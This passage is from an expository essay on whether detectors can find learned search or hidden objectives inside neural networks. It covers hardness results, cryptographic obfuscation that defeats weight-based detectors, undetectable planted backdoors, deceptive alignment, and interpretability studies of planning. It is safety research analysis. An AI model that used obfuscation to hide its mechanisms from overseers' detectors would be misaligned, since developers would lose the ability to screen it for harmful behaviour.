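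The tractable query, which looks for a *quasi-minimal* subnetwork, has weaker requirements. The subnetwork must give the right output and contain at least one known neuron whose removal breaks it, but its other neurons may all be unnecessary. To find such a subnetwork, an algorithm can consider removing neurons in a fixed order. The full network works and the empty one doesn't, so at some point removing a single neuron turns a working subnetwork into a failing one. Binary search finds such a point in about 20 tests for a million neurons.

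Adolfi and colleagues think that this explains the mixed record of automated circuit discovery. One well-known tool removes components one at a time if doing so has little effect on the output. It runs in polynomial time, so it probably can't solve the hard queries in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal subnetworks, which can look right on the test inputs but fail on others.

A subnetwork that gives the correct output, and from which no single neuron can be removed, may still not be the smallest one that works. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives an example with two binary inputs and six neurons. The network outputs 1 if an odd number of the neurons output 1, and its output always equals x₂. The first neuron outputs x₂, and the second and third both output x₁. Together these three give the correct output because the two copies of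 x₁ cancel out, and removing any one of the three makes the output wrong for some inputs. Yet the first neuron alone also gives the correct output, as does a different pair of neurons that cannot be reduced further. There can therefore be several good answers to the question of which neurons compute a function.

These results make one natural strategy, isolating a minimal mechanism and then inspecting it, unreliable in the worst case. But none of these queries tests whether a subnetwork performs a search, and a detector might recognise a search without finding the smallest set of neurons responsible for it.

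### Proving that something is unnecessary

If no setting of the switches satisfies the formula in the gated route-finder, then the switches, the gate and the search module do nothing. A developer could delete them, but proving that this is safe is hard. In *Less Is Harder Than More*, Simas (2026) studies when an input can be removed from a fixed system without changing its decisions. For systems described by circuits, checking whether even one input can be removed is coNP-complete.

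We can see why by adding a switch, y, to the route-finder and replacing g with ReLU(g + y − 1), which is 1 only if both g and y are 1. Turning y on can then change the output exactly when some setting of the other switches satisfies the formula, so y is removable exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. If some combinations of inputs can never occur, there may be several sets of inputs worth keeping, and deciding whether any of them is within a given size limit is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

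Simas also tests a classifier of handwritten digits that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 held-out images, 11 of the blocks are enough to reproduce every prediction. Across all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, 15 blocks are needed. A developer who relied on the held-out images would have removed four blocks that sometimes matter. Simas could check all possible images without running each one because the classifier was a decision tree. Its leaves divide the possible images into boxes with one prediction each, so it is enough to compare boxes with different predictions. Neural networks have no such convenient list of boxes.

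### What hardness leaves open

Hardness results describe how the work grows with size, but they don't determine how long any particular network would take. Even in the worst case, some methods are faster than trying every setting. The fastest algorithms with proven bounds for 3-SAT take roughly 1.31ⁿ steps, which for 300 variables is about 10³⁵, compared with 10⁹⁰ for trying every setting. That is still infeasible, but it shows that the size of the input space alone is a poor guide to how long a problem takes. The results also mostly depend on P differing from NP. If P equaled NP, every problem above that is NP-complete, coNP-complete or Σ₂ᵖ-complete would have a polynomial-time algorithm, though it might be too slow to be useful.

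The instances people meet in practice can be far easier than the worst case, because difficulty depends more on an instance's structure than on its size. Modern SAT solvers routinely handle formulas from hardware design with a million variables or more. Yet standard solvers can get stuck on a formula with under a thousand variables that encodes the obviously false claim that 30 pigeons fit into 29 holes with one pigeon per hole. Adolfi and colleagues point out that their NP-complete queries can be translated into SAT and given to these solvers, while the global search for a sufficient subnetwork appears to be too hard for such a translation.

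Network verification shows a similar gap between theory and practice. The leading verifiers compute bounds on each unit's value over the range of inputs they have to cover. If the bounds show that a ReLU unit's input is always positive or always negative, the unit behaves like a linear operation. If the input's sign is uncertain, the verifier splits the problem into two cases and tightens the bounds in each, dropping a case as soon as the bounds prove the property. With k uncertain units there could be 2ᵏ cases, but good bounds often eliminate most of them early. On the gated route-finder, with every switch left free, the verifier would in effect have to solve the 3-SAT formula.

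*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the state of the art in neural network verification. The competition tested tools on 25 sets of problems, with at most six hours per set, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on a machine with one 24 GB graphics card. One set used VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, whereas large language models have thousands of times as many.

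The range of inputs is probably a greater obstacle than the number of weights. A typical competition problem asks whether a classifier keeps the same label for every image within a small distance of one given image. A guarantee that a hidden search never activates would have to cover every input the network might receive. Kaulen and colleagues describe even the existing kind of verification as an open problem despite years of work.

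Verifiers can nevertheless answer some of the questions about subnetworks that are hard in general. Hadad and colleagues run a candidate subnetwork and the full network on the same input and use α,β-CROWN to bound the difference between their outputs. They proved this way that subnetworks of several vision models match the full model throughout small regions of inputs, whereas subnetworks that earlier methods had found by sampling could stop matching after arbitrarily small changes to the input. Stronger guarantees require a lot of computation. Ensuring that no single component can be removed can take a number of verifier calls quadratic in the number of components.

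Trained networks may still have some structure that makes them easy to analyze. Adolfi and colleagues accept this in principle but think the evidence so far suggests otherwise. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* conjectures instead that detection is easy for networks drawn from an ordinary training process. NP-hardness cannot settle this disagreement, because it guarantees only that hard networks exist and provides no way to generate them reliably. Cryptographers can generate problems that are hard on average, but they need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP.

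## The argument from program obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it computes the same function but nobody can efficiently determine how it works. This threatens detection more than NP-hardness does, because an efficient obfuscator would produce networks that are hard to analyze on demand. Given an ordinary network, it would almost always return a version whose workings are hidden even from a detector that reads all the weights. Whether such obfuscators exist depends on what they have to hide.

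### Hiding everything except the outputs

The most ambitious definition comes from Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, whose main results first appeared in 2001. They call an obfuscated program a *virtual black box* if anything that someone can efficiently compute from its code, they could also efficiently compute by only running it. More exactly, take any efficient algorithm A that reads the obfuscated circuit O(C) and returns one bit, such as a detector's verdict. There must be an efficient algorithm S that knows only the size of C and can only run C on chosen inputs, such that the difference

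|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 over any fixed power of the circuit's size. O(C) may be at most polynomially larger than C.

If an obfuscator could do this for every network, white-box access to the networks it produced would reveal no more than black-box access. Barak and colleagues proved that no such obfuscator exists. Their proof uses the fact that anyone who has a program's code can give that code to another program as input.

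Let a and b be random 100-bit strings, where a is a password and b is a reply. Program C returns b when its input is a, and returns zeros otherwise. Program D takes another program as its input, runs it on a, and returns 1 if the result is b. Anyone who has code for both can feed C to D and get 1. This works however thoroughly an obfuscator has scrambled them, because the scrambled C still returns b on input a. Suppose we replace C with a program Z that always returns zeros, so that D returns 0. Someone who can only query the programs cannot tell C from Z without guessing a, or giving D a program that happens to return b on input a. A million attempts succeed with a probability of less than 1 in 10²⁴. Someone with the code can therefore learn a bit that they could not learn from queries, and no obfuscator can prevent this. Adding an input bit that selects which of the two programs to run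 turns the pair into a single program.

The argument needs another step for circuits, because D has a fixed input length and the obfuscated circuit is too long to fit. Barak and colleagues have D output an encryption of a and apply single logic gates to encrypted bits, so that a tester can evaluate C gate by gate. This encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. An efficient obfuscator would provide such functions, so the proof that no efficient virtual black-box obfuscator exists needs no unproven assumption. If factoring is hard, counterexamples exist even in TC⁰, the class of shallow circuits that researchers use to bound what a transformer can compute in a single pass.

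Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as somewhat contrived, and it doesn't help much with detecting search. The bit that can be recovered from their programs is a property of the function they compute, and it can be recovered from any other program for that function. Whether a network searches is not a property of the function it computes.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out. With an *indistinguishability obfuscator*, if two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, no efficient algorithm can tell their obfuscated versions apart with more than a negligible advantage. This guarantee does not cover circuits that compute different functions, such as C and Z.

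An inefficient obfuscator can list all circuits of the same size as its input, in alphabetical order of their descriptions, and return the first one that computes the same function. Two equivalent circuits of equal size then produce the same output, so the output contains no information about how the original was constructed. Finding this circuit could take exponential time.

Despite its seemingly weak definition, an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator hides as much as any other method could. Suppose another method R hides a certain fact about a circuit C. If we pad C with idle gates until it is as large as R(C), the two circuits have the same size and compute the same function, so their obfuscated versions are indistinguishable. An efficient algorithm that could extract the fact from the obfuscated version of the padded C could therefore also extract it from the obfuscated version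 of R(C). But anyone holding R(C) could obfuscate it and run that algorithm, so R would not have hidden the fact.

For years, every proposed construction relied on new assumptions invented for the purpose, and cryptographers broke several of them. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions*, gave a construction for all polynomial-size circuits that is secure if four older assumptions hold:

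- Learning with errors (LWE): linear equations modulo a prime look random once someone adds a small error to each.
- Learning parity with noise (LPN) over large fields: the same is true if only a few equations contain errors, but those errors can be of any size.
- Simple pseudorandom generators: some function stretches a short random string into a polynomially longer one that looks random, even though each output bit depends on a constant number of input bits.
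- SXDH: in certain pairs of algebraic groups, someone who sees gˣ and gʸ cannot tell gˣʸ from a random element.

The construction needs these problems to resist even attackers with somewhat more than polynomial time. None of the assumptions has a proof, and all of them are stronger than P ≠ NP. But cryptographers had already studied them for years and used them for other purposes, such as public-key encryption. (A large quantum computer would break SXDH, so the guarantee covers only detectors that run on ordinary computers.)

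### The route-finders after obfuscation

To apply this to the Table and the Searcher, we first write both as circuits of logic gates, which is possible for any feedforward network at fixed precision. We then add idle gates to the smaller circuit until the two are the same size. They also return the same route for every journey, so they meet the conditions of the definition. After obfuscating either circuit, we can turn it back into a neural network, because ReLU units can implement logic gates.

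Now suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose one of the two circuits, obfuscates it and gives the result to a detector. Let s be the probability that the detector answers "search" when the original was the Searcher, and t the probability that it does so when the original was the Table. The detector is right with probability

½s + ½(1 − t) = ½ + ½(s − t).

If the detector is efficient, s − t is negligible, so it does hardly better than guessing. Having all the weights then gives it almost no advantage over a detector that can only run the network, even if it also has copies of both original circuits for comparison. Editing the weights doesn't help either, although raising the length of one road was enough to tell the original networks apart. Any efficient procedure that edits the obfuscated network, runs it and returns a verdict is itself a detector, so the same bound applies.

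The guarantee is asymptotic. The obfuscator takes a security parameter, and as this parameter grows, the detector's advantage becomes negligible and the obfuscated network gets larger. The calculation does not give a specific level of security for a particular town and network size.

The same argument applies to detecting what a network optimizes for. If minimizing distance and minimizing travel time give the same routes in a town, no efficient detector can determine which of the two the original network was minimizing once that network has been padded and obfuscated.

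The argument requires an alternative program that gives the same outputs without searching. With 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of road closures, the plain table is too large to serve as that alternative. If every circuit up to a given size that handles the closures correctly had to search, one could infer from the network's size and behaviour that it searches, even after obfuscation. But nobody knows how to prove such a claim for realistic tasks.

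### Is an obfuscated search still a search?

One might object that obfuscation leaves the detector nothing to detect. The inefficient obfuscator turns the Table and the Searcher into the same circuit, so asking which of them searched is a question about the circuit's history, not about how it works. If P equaled NP, this obfuscator would run in polynomial time. Efficient obfuscation may also destroy the search, in which case a detector that outputs "no search" for both programs would be correct.

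For the kind of obfuscator that Jain and colleagues built, anyone who knows the obfuscator's random choices can usually tell which original an obfuscated circuit came from. They can run the obfuscator on both possible originals with the same choices and see which result matches. This is only a partial reply, because a circuit made from one that searches does not necessarily search itself.

A better reply is that obfuscation makes the presence of search less useful as a warning sign, whichever definition of search is philosophically correct. If an efficient procedure can check the definition, it must classify each of the two obfuscated networks as searching almost equally often. If it classifies both as not searching, a developer who screens out networks that search will accept the obfuscated Searcher, which returns the same routes as the original, including any that cause harm. If it classifies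 both as searching, the developer will reject an obfuscated table. A definition could separate the two networks, but no efficient detector could apply it.

ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* describes a similar difficulty with a single circuit that can produce the same output for different reasons. Its main example is Fermat's test for prime numbers. To test n, it picks a random number r below n and checks whether rⁿ leaves remainder r when divided by n. Primes always pass, but so do a few composite numbers, such as 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. The number 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16 (each prime factor minus one) all happen to divide 560. Better tests can separate these numbers from primes, but mathematicians knew Fermat's test long before they found one.

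ARC hoped that sufficiently distinct mechanisms could always be told apart efficiently, and knew of no clear counterexample. The post nevertheless gives perhaps a 20% chance that a useful formal version of this is true. Obfuscation suggests a candidate counterexample. One route-finder uses search for northbound journeys and the table for all others, and a second does the reverse. After both are padded and obfuscated, no efficient procedure can tell which mechanism the original used for a given northbound journey. This refutes the hope only if the two mechanisms remain distinct after obfuscation, which is disputed. ARC acknowledges that "distinct mechanisms" is hard to define, and that people could adjust the definition to avoid awkward examples.

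Two networks that agree on every input also cannot differ in the harm they cause, so less is at stake in telling them apart. But the threat extends to networks whose outputs differ. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* reports that cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some deliberately planted behaviours are undetectable from the weights.

### Does white-box access ever help?

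Only white-box access could help detect structural properties, and obfuscation can make it useless. For behavioural properties, the question is whether efficient inspection of a circuit can ever reveal more about its function than efficient testing. Barak and colleagues stated a conjecture that it cannot, as an efficient analogue of Rice's theorem. Under this conjecture, if an efficient randomized algorithm can decide a behavioural property from a circuit's description, another efficient randomized algorithm can decide it by querying the circuit, given only the circuit's size.

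The conjecture has to allow for queries because some behavioural properties are easy to decide. Whether a circuit returns 0 when all its inputs are 0 is a non-trivial property, but it can be checked by running the circuit once. Finding out whether any of 2ⁿ inputs produces a 1 takes about 2ⁿ queries in the worst case. If P equaled NP, an algorithm that reads the circuit could answer this in polynomial time, and the conjecture would be false. Proving the conjecture would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which is well beyond current methods.

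Disproving the conjecture also looks hard. Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues (2017), in *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?*, call it the Black-Box Hypothesis and show that certain ways of refuting it would yield a surprisingly fast algorithm for circuit satisfiability. In the simplest case, the refutation would be an algorithm that reads any circuit and quickly determines whether the number of inputs that produce a 1 is odd. Determining this through queries alone requires trying every input, because changing a single output would reverse the answer.

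We could use this algorithm to test whether a circuit has any satisfying input. Valiant and Vazirani's randomized method turns the circuit into a short list of new circuits. If the original has no satisfying input, neither does any circuit on the list. If the original has at least one, then with probability at least a half, some circuit on the list has exactly one. So if any circuit on the list has an odd number of satisfying inputs, the original is satisfiable, and repeating the process makes us unlikely to miss a satisfiable circuit.

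Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this to other properties that are easy to decide from the circuit. They need a function f that has a fairly small circuit and exponentially many sensitive inputs, meaning inputs where flipping f's output would change whether f has the property. They combine f with a circuit that has at most one satisfying input, so that f's output flips only on that input, if it exists. They also shift the position of the flip at random so that it may land on a sensitive input. If the property changes, the circuit is satisfiable. With further steps to raise the success rate, this gives circuits of less than exponential size for solving satisfiability. They conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false exactly when circuit satisfiability has a somewhat efficient algorithm.

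*Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) describes the original hypothesis as a major open problem, but proves versions of it for weak detectors. For example, no detector that is itself a polynomial-size, constant-depth circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can decide a non-trivial behavioural property of general circuits. The proof resembles the one for Rice's theorem. Given an input y and a function h that is too hard for the detector to compute, one can build a circuit that computes h(y) and then, depending on the result, behaves like one of two other circuits. Only one of those two has the property, so a detector for the property would reveal h(y). The result doesn't apply to a detector that can run the circuit it is given, as any realistic detector could.

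White-box access helps in some settings. If one-way functions exist, it helps with the programs that Barak and colleagues built to resist obfuscation, because reading the code reveals a secret that queries do not. This refutes the version of their conjecture in which the detector only has to be right about a chosen family of circuits. Impagliazzo and colleagues give a less artificial example: read-once branching programs, which test one input bit at a time and never test the same bit twice along a path. With access to the program, one can check whether any input leads to "yes" by looking for a path through a diagram, while checking by queries alone may take exponentially many. A detector that only has to handle networks with a helpful structure could benefit in the same way.

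Being able to read a circuit also doesn't make every natural problem easy. Any large group of people must contain a sizeable set who all know one another or who are all strangers. *White-Box vs. Black-Box Complexity of Search Problems* considers the task of finding such a set when a circuit reports whether any two people know each other. Under a standard assumption about hash functions, the task is hard even for someone who can read the circuit, and even if they only need a much smaller set than the one guaranteed to exist. The paper also cautions that black-box hardness does not always carry over to the white-box setting.

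### From deliberate obfuscation to training

These results show that someone could deliberately hide a search in principle, but doing so in practice would take a great deal of computation. *Visions in Theoretical Computer Science* (2021), a report on the field's research priorities, judged that secure obfuscation needed much more progress to become practical. Someone would also have to choose to obfuscate the finished circuit as a separate step.

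Ordinary training by gradient descent doesn't convert the network into logic gates or encrypt its intermediate values. ARC considers it rather unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as cryptographic obfuscation. It finds a looser kind of obfuscation much more plausible, since most trained networks remain largely unreadable despite interpretability researchers' efforts. But the cryptographic proofs don't cover this looser kind, and better methods may still allow researchers to read networks that nobody can read today.

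## The view that worst cases say little about trained networks

So far, every network that defeats a detector was designed to be difficult. Ordinary developers don't design such networks, and perhaps gradient descent doesn't produce them either. The blog post that proved backdoor detection NP-hard conjectures that it doesn't, while Adolfi and colleagues doubt this. Neither side has a proof, so the disagreement has to be judged on how training works and what researchers have found inside trained networks.

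### Undecidable problems in daily use

Compilers are an encouraging precedent. No procedure can decide for every program whether a given line of code will ever run, yet compilers routinely delete the lines they can prove will never run and keep the rest.

Tools that check programs for errors work in a similar way. Suppose an array has entries numbered 0 to 99, and a loop reads them using a counter that starts at 0 and stops before 100. An analyser can determine, without running the program, that the counter stays between 0 and 99, so the loop never reads past the end of the array. If the counter instead depended on the solution to an arithmetic puzzle, the analyser would be unable to determine its range and would issue a warning, even if the program were safe. The tool is useful because most loops are like the first one.

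But most loops look like that because programmers want other people to understand their code. Programmers also adapt to their tools. A type checker, which verifies that a program never does things like add a number to a name, rejects some harmless programs, and the programmer then rewrites them. Gradient descent does not normally get this kind of feedback. When people write programs to evade analysis, as malware authors do, the same tools often fail. The precedent shows that undecidability need not matter much in practice, but how much it matters depends on where the programs come from.

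### What small steps can build

Each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of the network's error, on a sample of the training data. A single step can increase the overall loss, but over many steps the loss has to come down. A complicated mechanism is therefore unlikely to develop unless its early, incomplete versions already help or arise as a by-product of something else that helps.

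The gated route-finder, whose search module affects the output only when the switches satisfy a formula, would be hard to build by gradient descent. If no training example opens the gate, the module has no effect on the loss, so gradient descent has no signal for assembling a search there. The gate would be hard to learn for a similar reason, since implementing half of a difficult formula doesn't help a network learn to return routes. The hardness proofs show that weights for such a network exist, but they don't show that gradient descent can reach them.

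Training may also favour reusable components, because a component that helps with thousands of examples is reinforced more often than one that helps with a single example. If trained networks consist mostly of general-purpose components, an investigator who has understood a component in one context can recognise it in others. This argument is informal and doesn't follow from the theorems about what gradient descent can learn.

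Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, offer the related hypothesis that a language model may learn to plan only after exhausting simpler ways to reduce its loss, because planning is resource-intensive. Standard training also puts little pressure on a model to plan, because the model predicts each word of an existing text. If it fails to choose "an" in preparation for "accountant", the text supplies the "an" anyway. Reinforcement learning may create more pressure, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. But Hanna and Ameisen also found that models use different mechanisms to plan in different tasks. A detector that recognised one mechanism could miss the others, so structure may be only partly reusable across tasks.

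### Look-ahead in a chess network

The earliest of the studies that found something like a search examined Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally combines a neural network with a hand-written search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the hand-written search and studied the network alone, which has 109 million weights and chooses a move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solves but a weaker version does not, reasoning that simple rules of thumb would probably fail on these.

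The network keeps separate activations, or intermediate values, for each square of the board. For each puzzle, Jenner and colleagues altered the board slightly in a way that changed the network's preferred move but had little effect on the weaker network. They then copied the activations for one square at one layer from the altered board's run into the original run. If the network looks ahead, this should lower the correct move's probability most for squares that matter later in the winning line. The square where the player's piece would land on the third move, counting the opponent's reply as the second, was unusually important. Replacing its activations at layer 10 had an average effect large enough to lower a 50% probability for the correct first move to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had less than a third of this effect, measured in log odds.

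They also found that one attention head, a component that moves information between squares, often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one number in this head to zero did enough damage to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less. They then trained a probe, a small classifier that reads activations, to predict where the third move would land. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% when they trained it on a network with random weights.

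These experiments show that information about a future move influences the present one, but not how the network works out the future move. Jenner and colleagues examined only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares alternatives, which it would have to do to count as searching. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) provides some evidence that it does. In 609 puzzles with alternative lines, disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose another. Cruz also found traces of the seventh move, and the attention head that mattered for the third move also mattered for the fifth and seventh, which suggests that the network partly reuses the same mechanism. But the results varied widely with the pattern of squares in a puzzle, and for some patterns no single head mattered much.

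The network can also find the right move but play a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move the network would choose if its later layers contributed nothing. They collected 8,648 puzzles where an intermediate layer had the right answer but the final output was wrong. Look-ahead appeared to work normally in these puzzles, but the last layers shifted towards safer play, often replacing a winning sacrifice with a quiet move. When they adjusted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

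This result complicates the argument for looking inside networks because knowing their structure helps predict their behaviour. Someone who had found Leela's look-ahead and understood it perfectly would still have predicted the wrong move in thousands of positions. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that finding a mechanism is not enough to predict what a model will do.

### Planning in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until every box is on a target. Because boxes can't be pulled, one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Two groups studied a kind of recurrent network trained to play the game by reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of what its actions will do.

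In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) guessed that a plan might record, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Probes predicted both directions far better from the network's activations than from the picture of the board. The plans also improved when the network had extra time before its first move.

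To test whether these plans caused the network's actions, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations so that the plan avoided the short route and started along the long one. When they edited the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for edits based on random probes. For box routes, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%. The network seemed to extend paths forward from boxes and backward from targets at the same time, but the evidence for this consisted of examples.

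*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* goes further by reading much of the algorithm from the weights of a similar network. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers that lines up with the board. Of these, 59 store planned movements, such as "a box on this square will go right". The weights between the channels extend each path one square at a time. When a path hits a wall, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases it, and when two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. Erasing what the 59 path channels stored from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Some of this gap exists because there are more path channels, but erasing a random 37 of them still cut the share solved by 41.3%.

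The explanation also passed a harder test. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, and its plans faded over longer distances. The researchers got it to solve a 40 × 40 level by multiplying the weights that extend paths by 1.4. They also found the same main components in four other networks they trained separately. This is probably the best evidence for the optimistic view, because ordinary training produced a planner that people could largely understand.

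Even so, 21 of the channels remain unexplained, and it is debatable whether this is learned optimization in the strict sense. The researchers say it is, citing channel activations that behave roughly like estimates of how good each move is. But the training objective penalizes every step, and these activations do not record path length. The network usually picks the shorter path because that path connects a box to a target first. The search therefore tends to favor short paths, but the network does not seem to represent path length as a criterion. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires an explicitly represented objective, so someone who looked for one that included path length would not find it.

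### Planned rhymes in language models

In 2025, Anthropic reported an example of planning in its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model started the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" feature made the line end with "habit" and changed the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers added an unrelated planned word in 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and Anthropic says its method reveals only part of what happens inside the model.

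Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, object that this evidence rests on a few persuasive examples from a model that outsiders can't inspect. They used a simpler method on 23 open models. They took two groups of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "sick" and those that rhyme with "pain", and calculated the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups at the end of the first line. Adding a multiple of this difference at a single word or line break usually changed the rhyme of the second line. The words before the rhyme changed too. They conclude that planning is universal and appears even in models with a billion weights.

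Two later studies of open models are more cautious. Hanna and Ameisen count something as planning only if an internal representation of a future word causes the model to write that word and also to prepare for it. The largest of the five Qwen-3 models they analyzed, with 14 billion weights, met this standard when choosing between "a" and "an" before a noun it had not yet written. Removing the features for the planned noun made the model worse at choosing "an". In couplets, the models represented roughly what sound to end on but did little to prepare for it. Changing the planned rhyme led them to write a different line, but that line was not a better lead-in to the new rhyme.

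Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models with up to 70 billion weights. In the largest model of each of three families, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. Replacing those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme in up to 63% of cases in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in every other model, because those models kept drawing on the last word of the first line. The probe alone would have suggested that all three of the largest models used a plan stored at the line break, but only Gemma-3-27B did.

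The disagreement between these studies is partly about definitions. Maar and colleagues changed activations at whichever position gave the largest effect, including the last word of the first line. A change there might alter a plan, or only the model's record of which word it has to rhyme with. Even a clear case of planning a rhyme is only weak evidence of learned optimization, since a model can select "rabbit" in advance without comparing many options by an internal criterion.

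### From finding a search to ruling one out

In all of these studies, the investigators had a good idea of what to look for, because chess players look ahead, Sokoban levels require planning, and couplets rhyme. Jenner and colleagues discarded puzzles that Leela got wrong because they would not have known which line of play to look for in those. Bush and colleagues chose the contents of the plan before they trained any probes. A developer worried about an unintended target has no such guide, because they don't know what the network's search is for.

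Researchers also have more reason to publish when they find a plan than when they find nothing, so published successes don't show how often these methods work. The studies by Hanna and Ameisen and by Ma and Rui are useful partly because they include cases where planning was weak or absent.

A larger problem is that finding one search doesn't show that there is no other. Once someone has identified a search, others can test it by intervening on it. Showing that there is no search means covering everything the network might do, which is why such guarantees are coNP-hard in the worst case. Even the detailed account of the Sokoban network could miss a second process in the unexplained channels. The methods used on language models also leave out parts of the computation. Hanna and Ameisen's technique, for instance, takes the model's attention patterns as given.

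Defenders of the optimistic view can reply that developers don't need certainty. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a network contains a harmful search, and has a method that detects 90% of such searches and never raises a false alarm. If the method finds nothing, the chance drops to 0.02/0.82, or about 2%. If the method detects only 30% of them, the chance drops only to 0.14/0.94, or about 15%. Researchers can measure the detection rate only on searches they already know about, which are likely to be easier to find than unknown ones. The reply also depends on nothing in training favouring concealment, which may not be true of a network capable of deceptive alignment.

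The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the view. Ordinary training sometimes produces searches that people can find and partly understand, so the impossibility results are no reason to stop looking. But the evidence doesn't show that most learned searches are like this, and none of the methods used so far can certify that a network has no search. Certifying that would require accounting for everything the network computes, including the parts nobody thought to examine.

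## Heuristic explanations and the conjecture that they always exist

Nobody knows how to prove that a large network contains no unintended search. ARC is trying to develop explanations that are weaker than proofs, which support a best guess about a network's behaviour and can be revised. It conjectures that every sufficiently surprising behaviour has such an explanation. ARC doesn't expect people to be able to read these explanations, and plans to feed them to algorithms that test a network for specific dangers.

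### Where proofs run into trouble

The Alignment Research Center's doubts about proofs come partly from an experiment by Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others (2024), which it discusses in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. Gross and his co-authors trained a small transformer to pick out the largest of several numbers, then proved several lower bounds on its accuracy. One proof checks every input, so it gives the exact accuracy but is very long. At the other extreme, a one-line proof shows that the accuracy is at least 0%. The proofs in between use facts about the network's structure, and the more structure a proof uses, the shorter it can be for a given bound.

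This supports the common intuition among mathematicians that short proofs offer more insight. But the best available bound also got looser as the proofs got shorter, and ARC expects proofs to fail for large networks for this reason. A proof has to allow for every way parts of the network might affect one another, including ways irrelevant to the behaviour in question. Suppose 1,000 incidental interactions can each shift an output by up to 0.01 in either direction. Without more information about them, a proof must allow for a total shift of 10. If the shifts are unrelated, they mostly cancel out, and the total is typically no more than about 0.3.

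It is also hard to prove that things are unrelated. Mathematicians believe that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, because they see no reason why any digit should be favoured, but nobody has proved it. ARC gives a similar example from an image classifier, in which one curve-detecting neuron feeds another. Researchers conclude from the weights between them that the first drives the second. A proof would have to show that no other neuron cancels the effect, but in practice researchers assume that none does until someone finds one that does.

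ARC wants to turn that assumption into a formal method. A heuristic explanation describes some of the network's structure, and the estimate based on it treats everything else as unstructured. ARC produced a heuristic explanation for the network that finds the largest number, following the outline of one of the proofs but approximating the error terms instead of bounding them. Its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' lower bounds. This is encouraging, though the network was tiny and already well understood.

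### The presumption of independence

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) provides the main tool for filling in what an explanation leaves out. If we know the averages of two quantities X and Y but nothing about how they are related, our default estimate for the average of XY is the product of their averages. For two events, this means multiplying their probabilities.

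Number theorists reason this way about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A random number below N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. If we treat "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" as independent, both hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs below N. This estimate grows without limit as N increases, which suggests that there are infinitely many twin primes, though nobody has proved it.

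Such an estimate can be wrong by chance. It gives about one pair of twin primes between 10,000 and 10,100, but there are four. It can also be wrong because it misses some structure. The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 1, but one number in each such pair is even, so 2 and 3 are the only example. For twin primes, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%, mostly because x + 2 is always odd when x is an odd prime. Someone could still discover a correction that changes the estimate completely.

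The presumption also gives quick answers about the gated route-finder, whose search turns on only when its switches satisfy a formula. A clause with three different variables fails for one setting in eight. If we treat the three clauses of the example formula as independent, we expect (7/8)³ of the 16 settings to satisfy it, or about 10.7. If we then learn that no two of these clauses can fail at once, we can add their chances of failing instead, which gives the correct count, 10.

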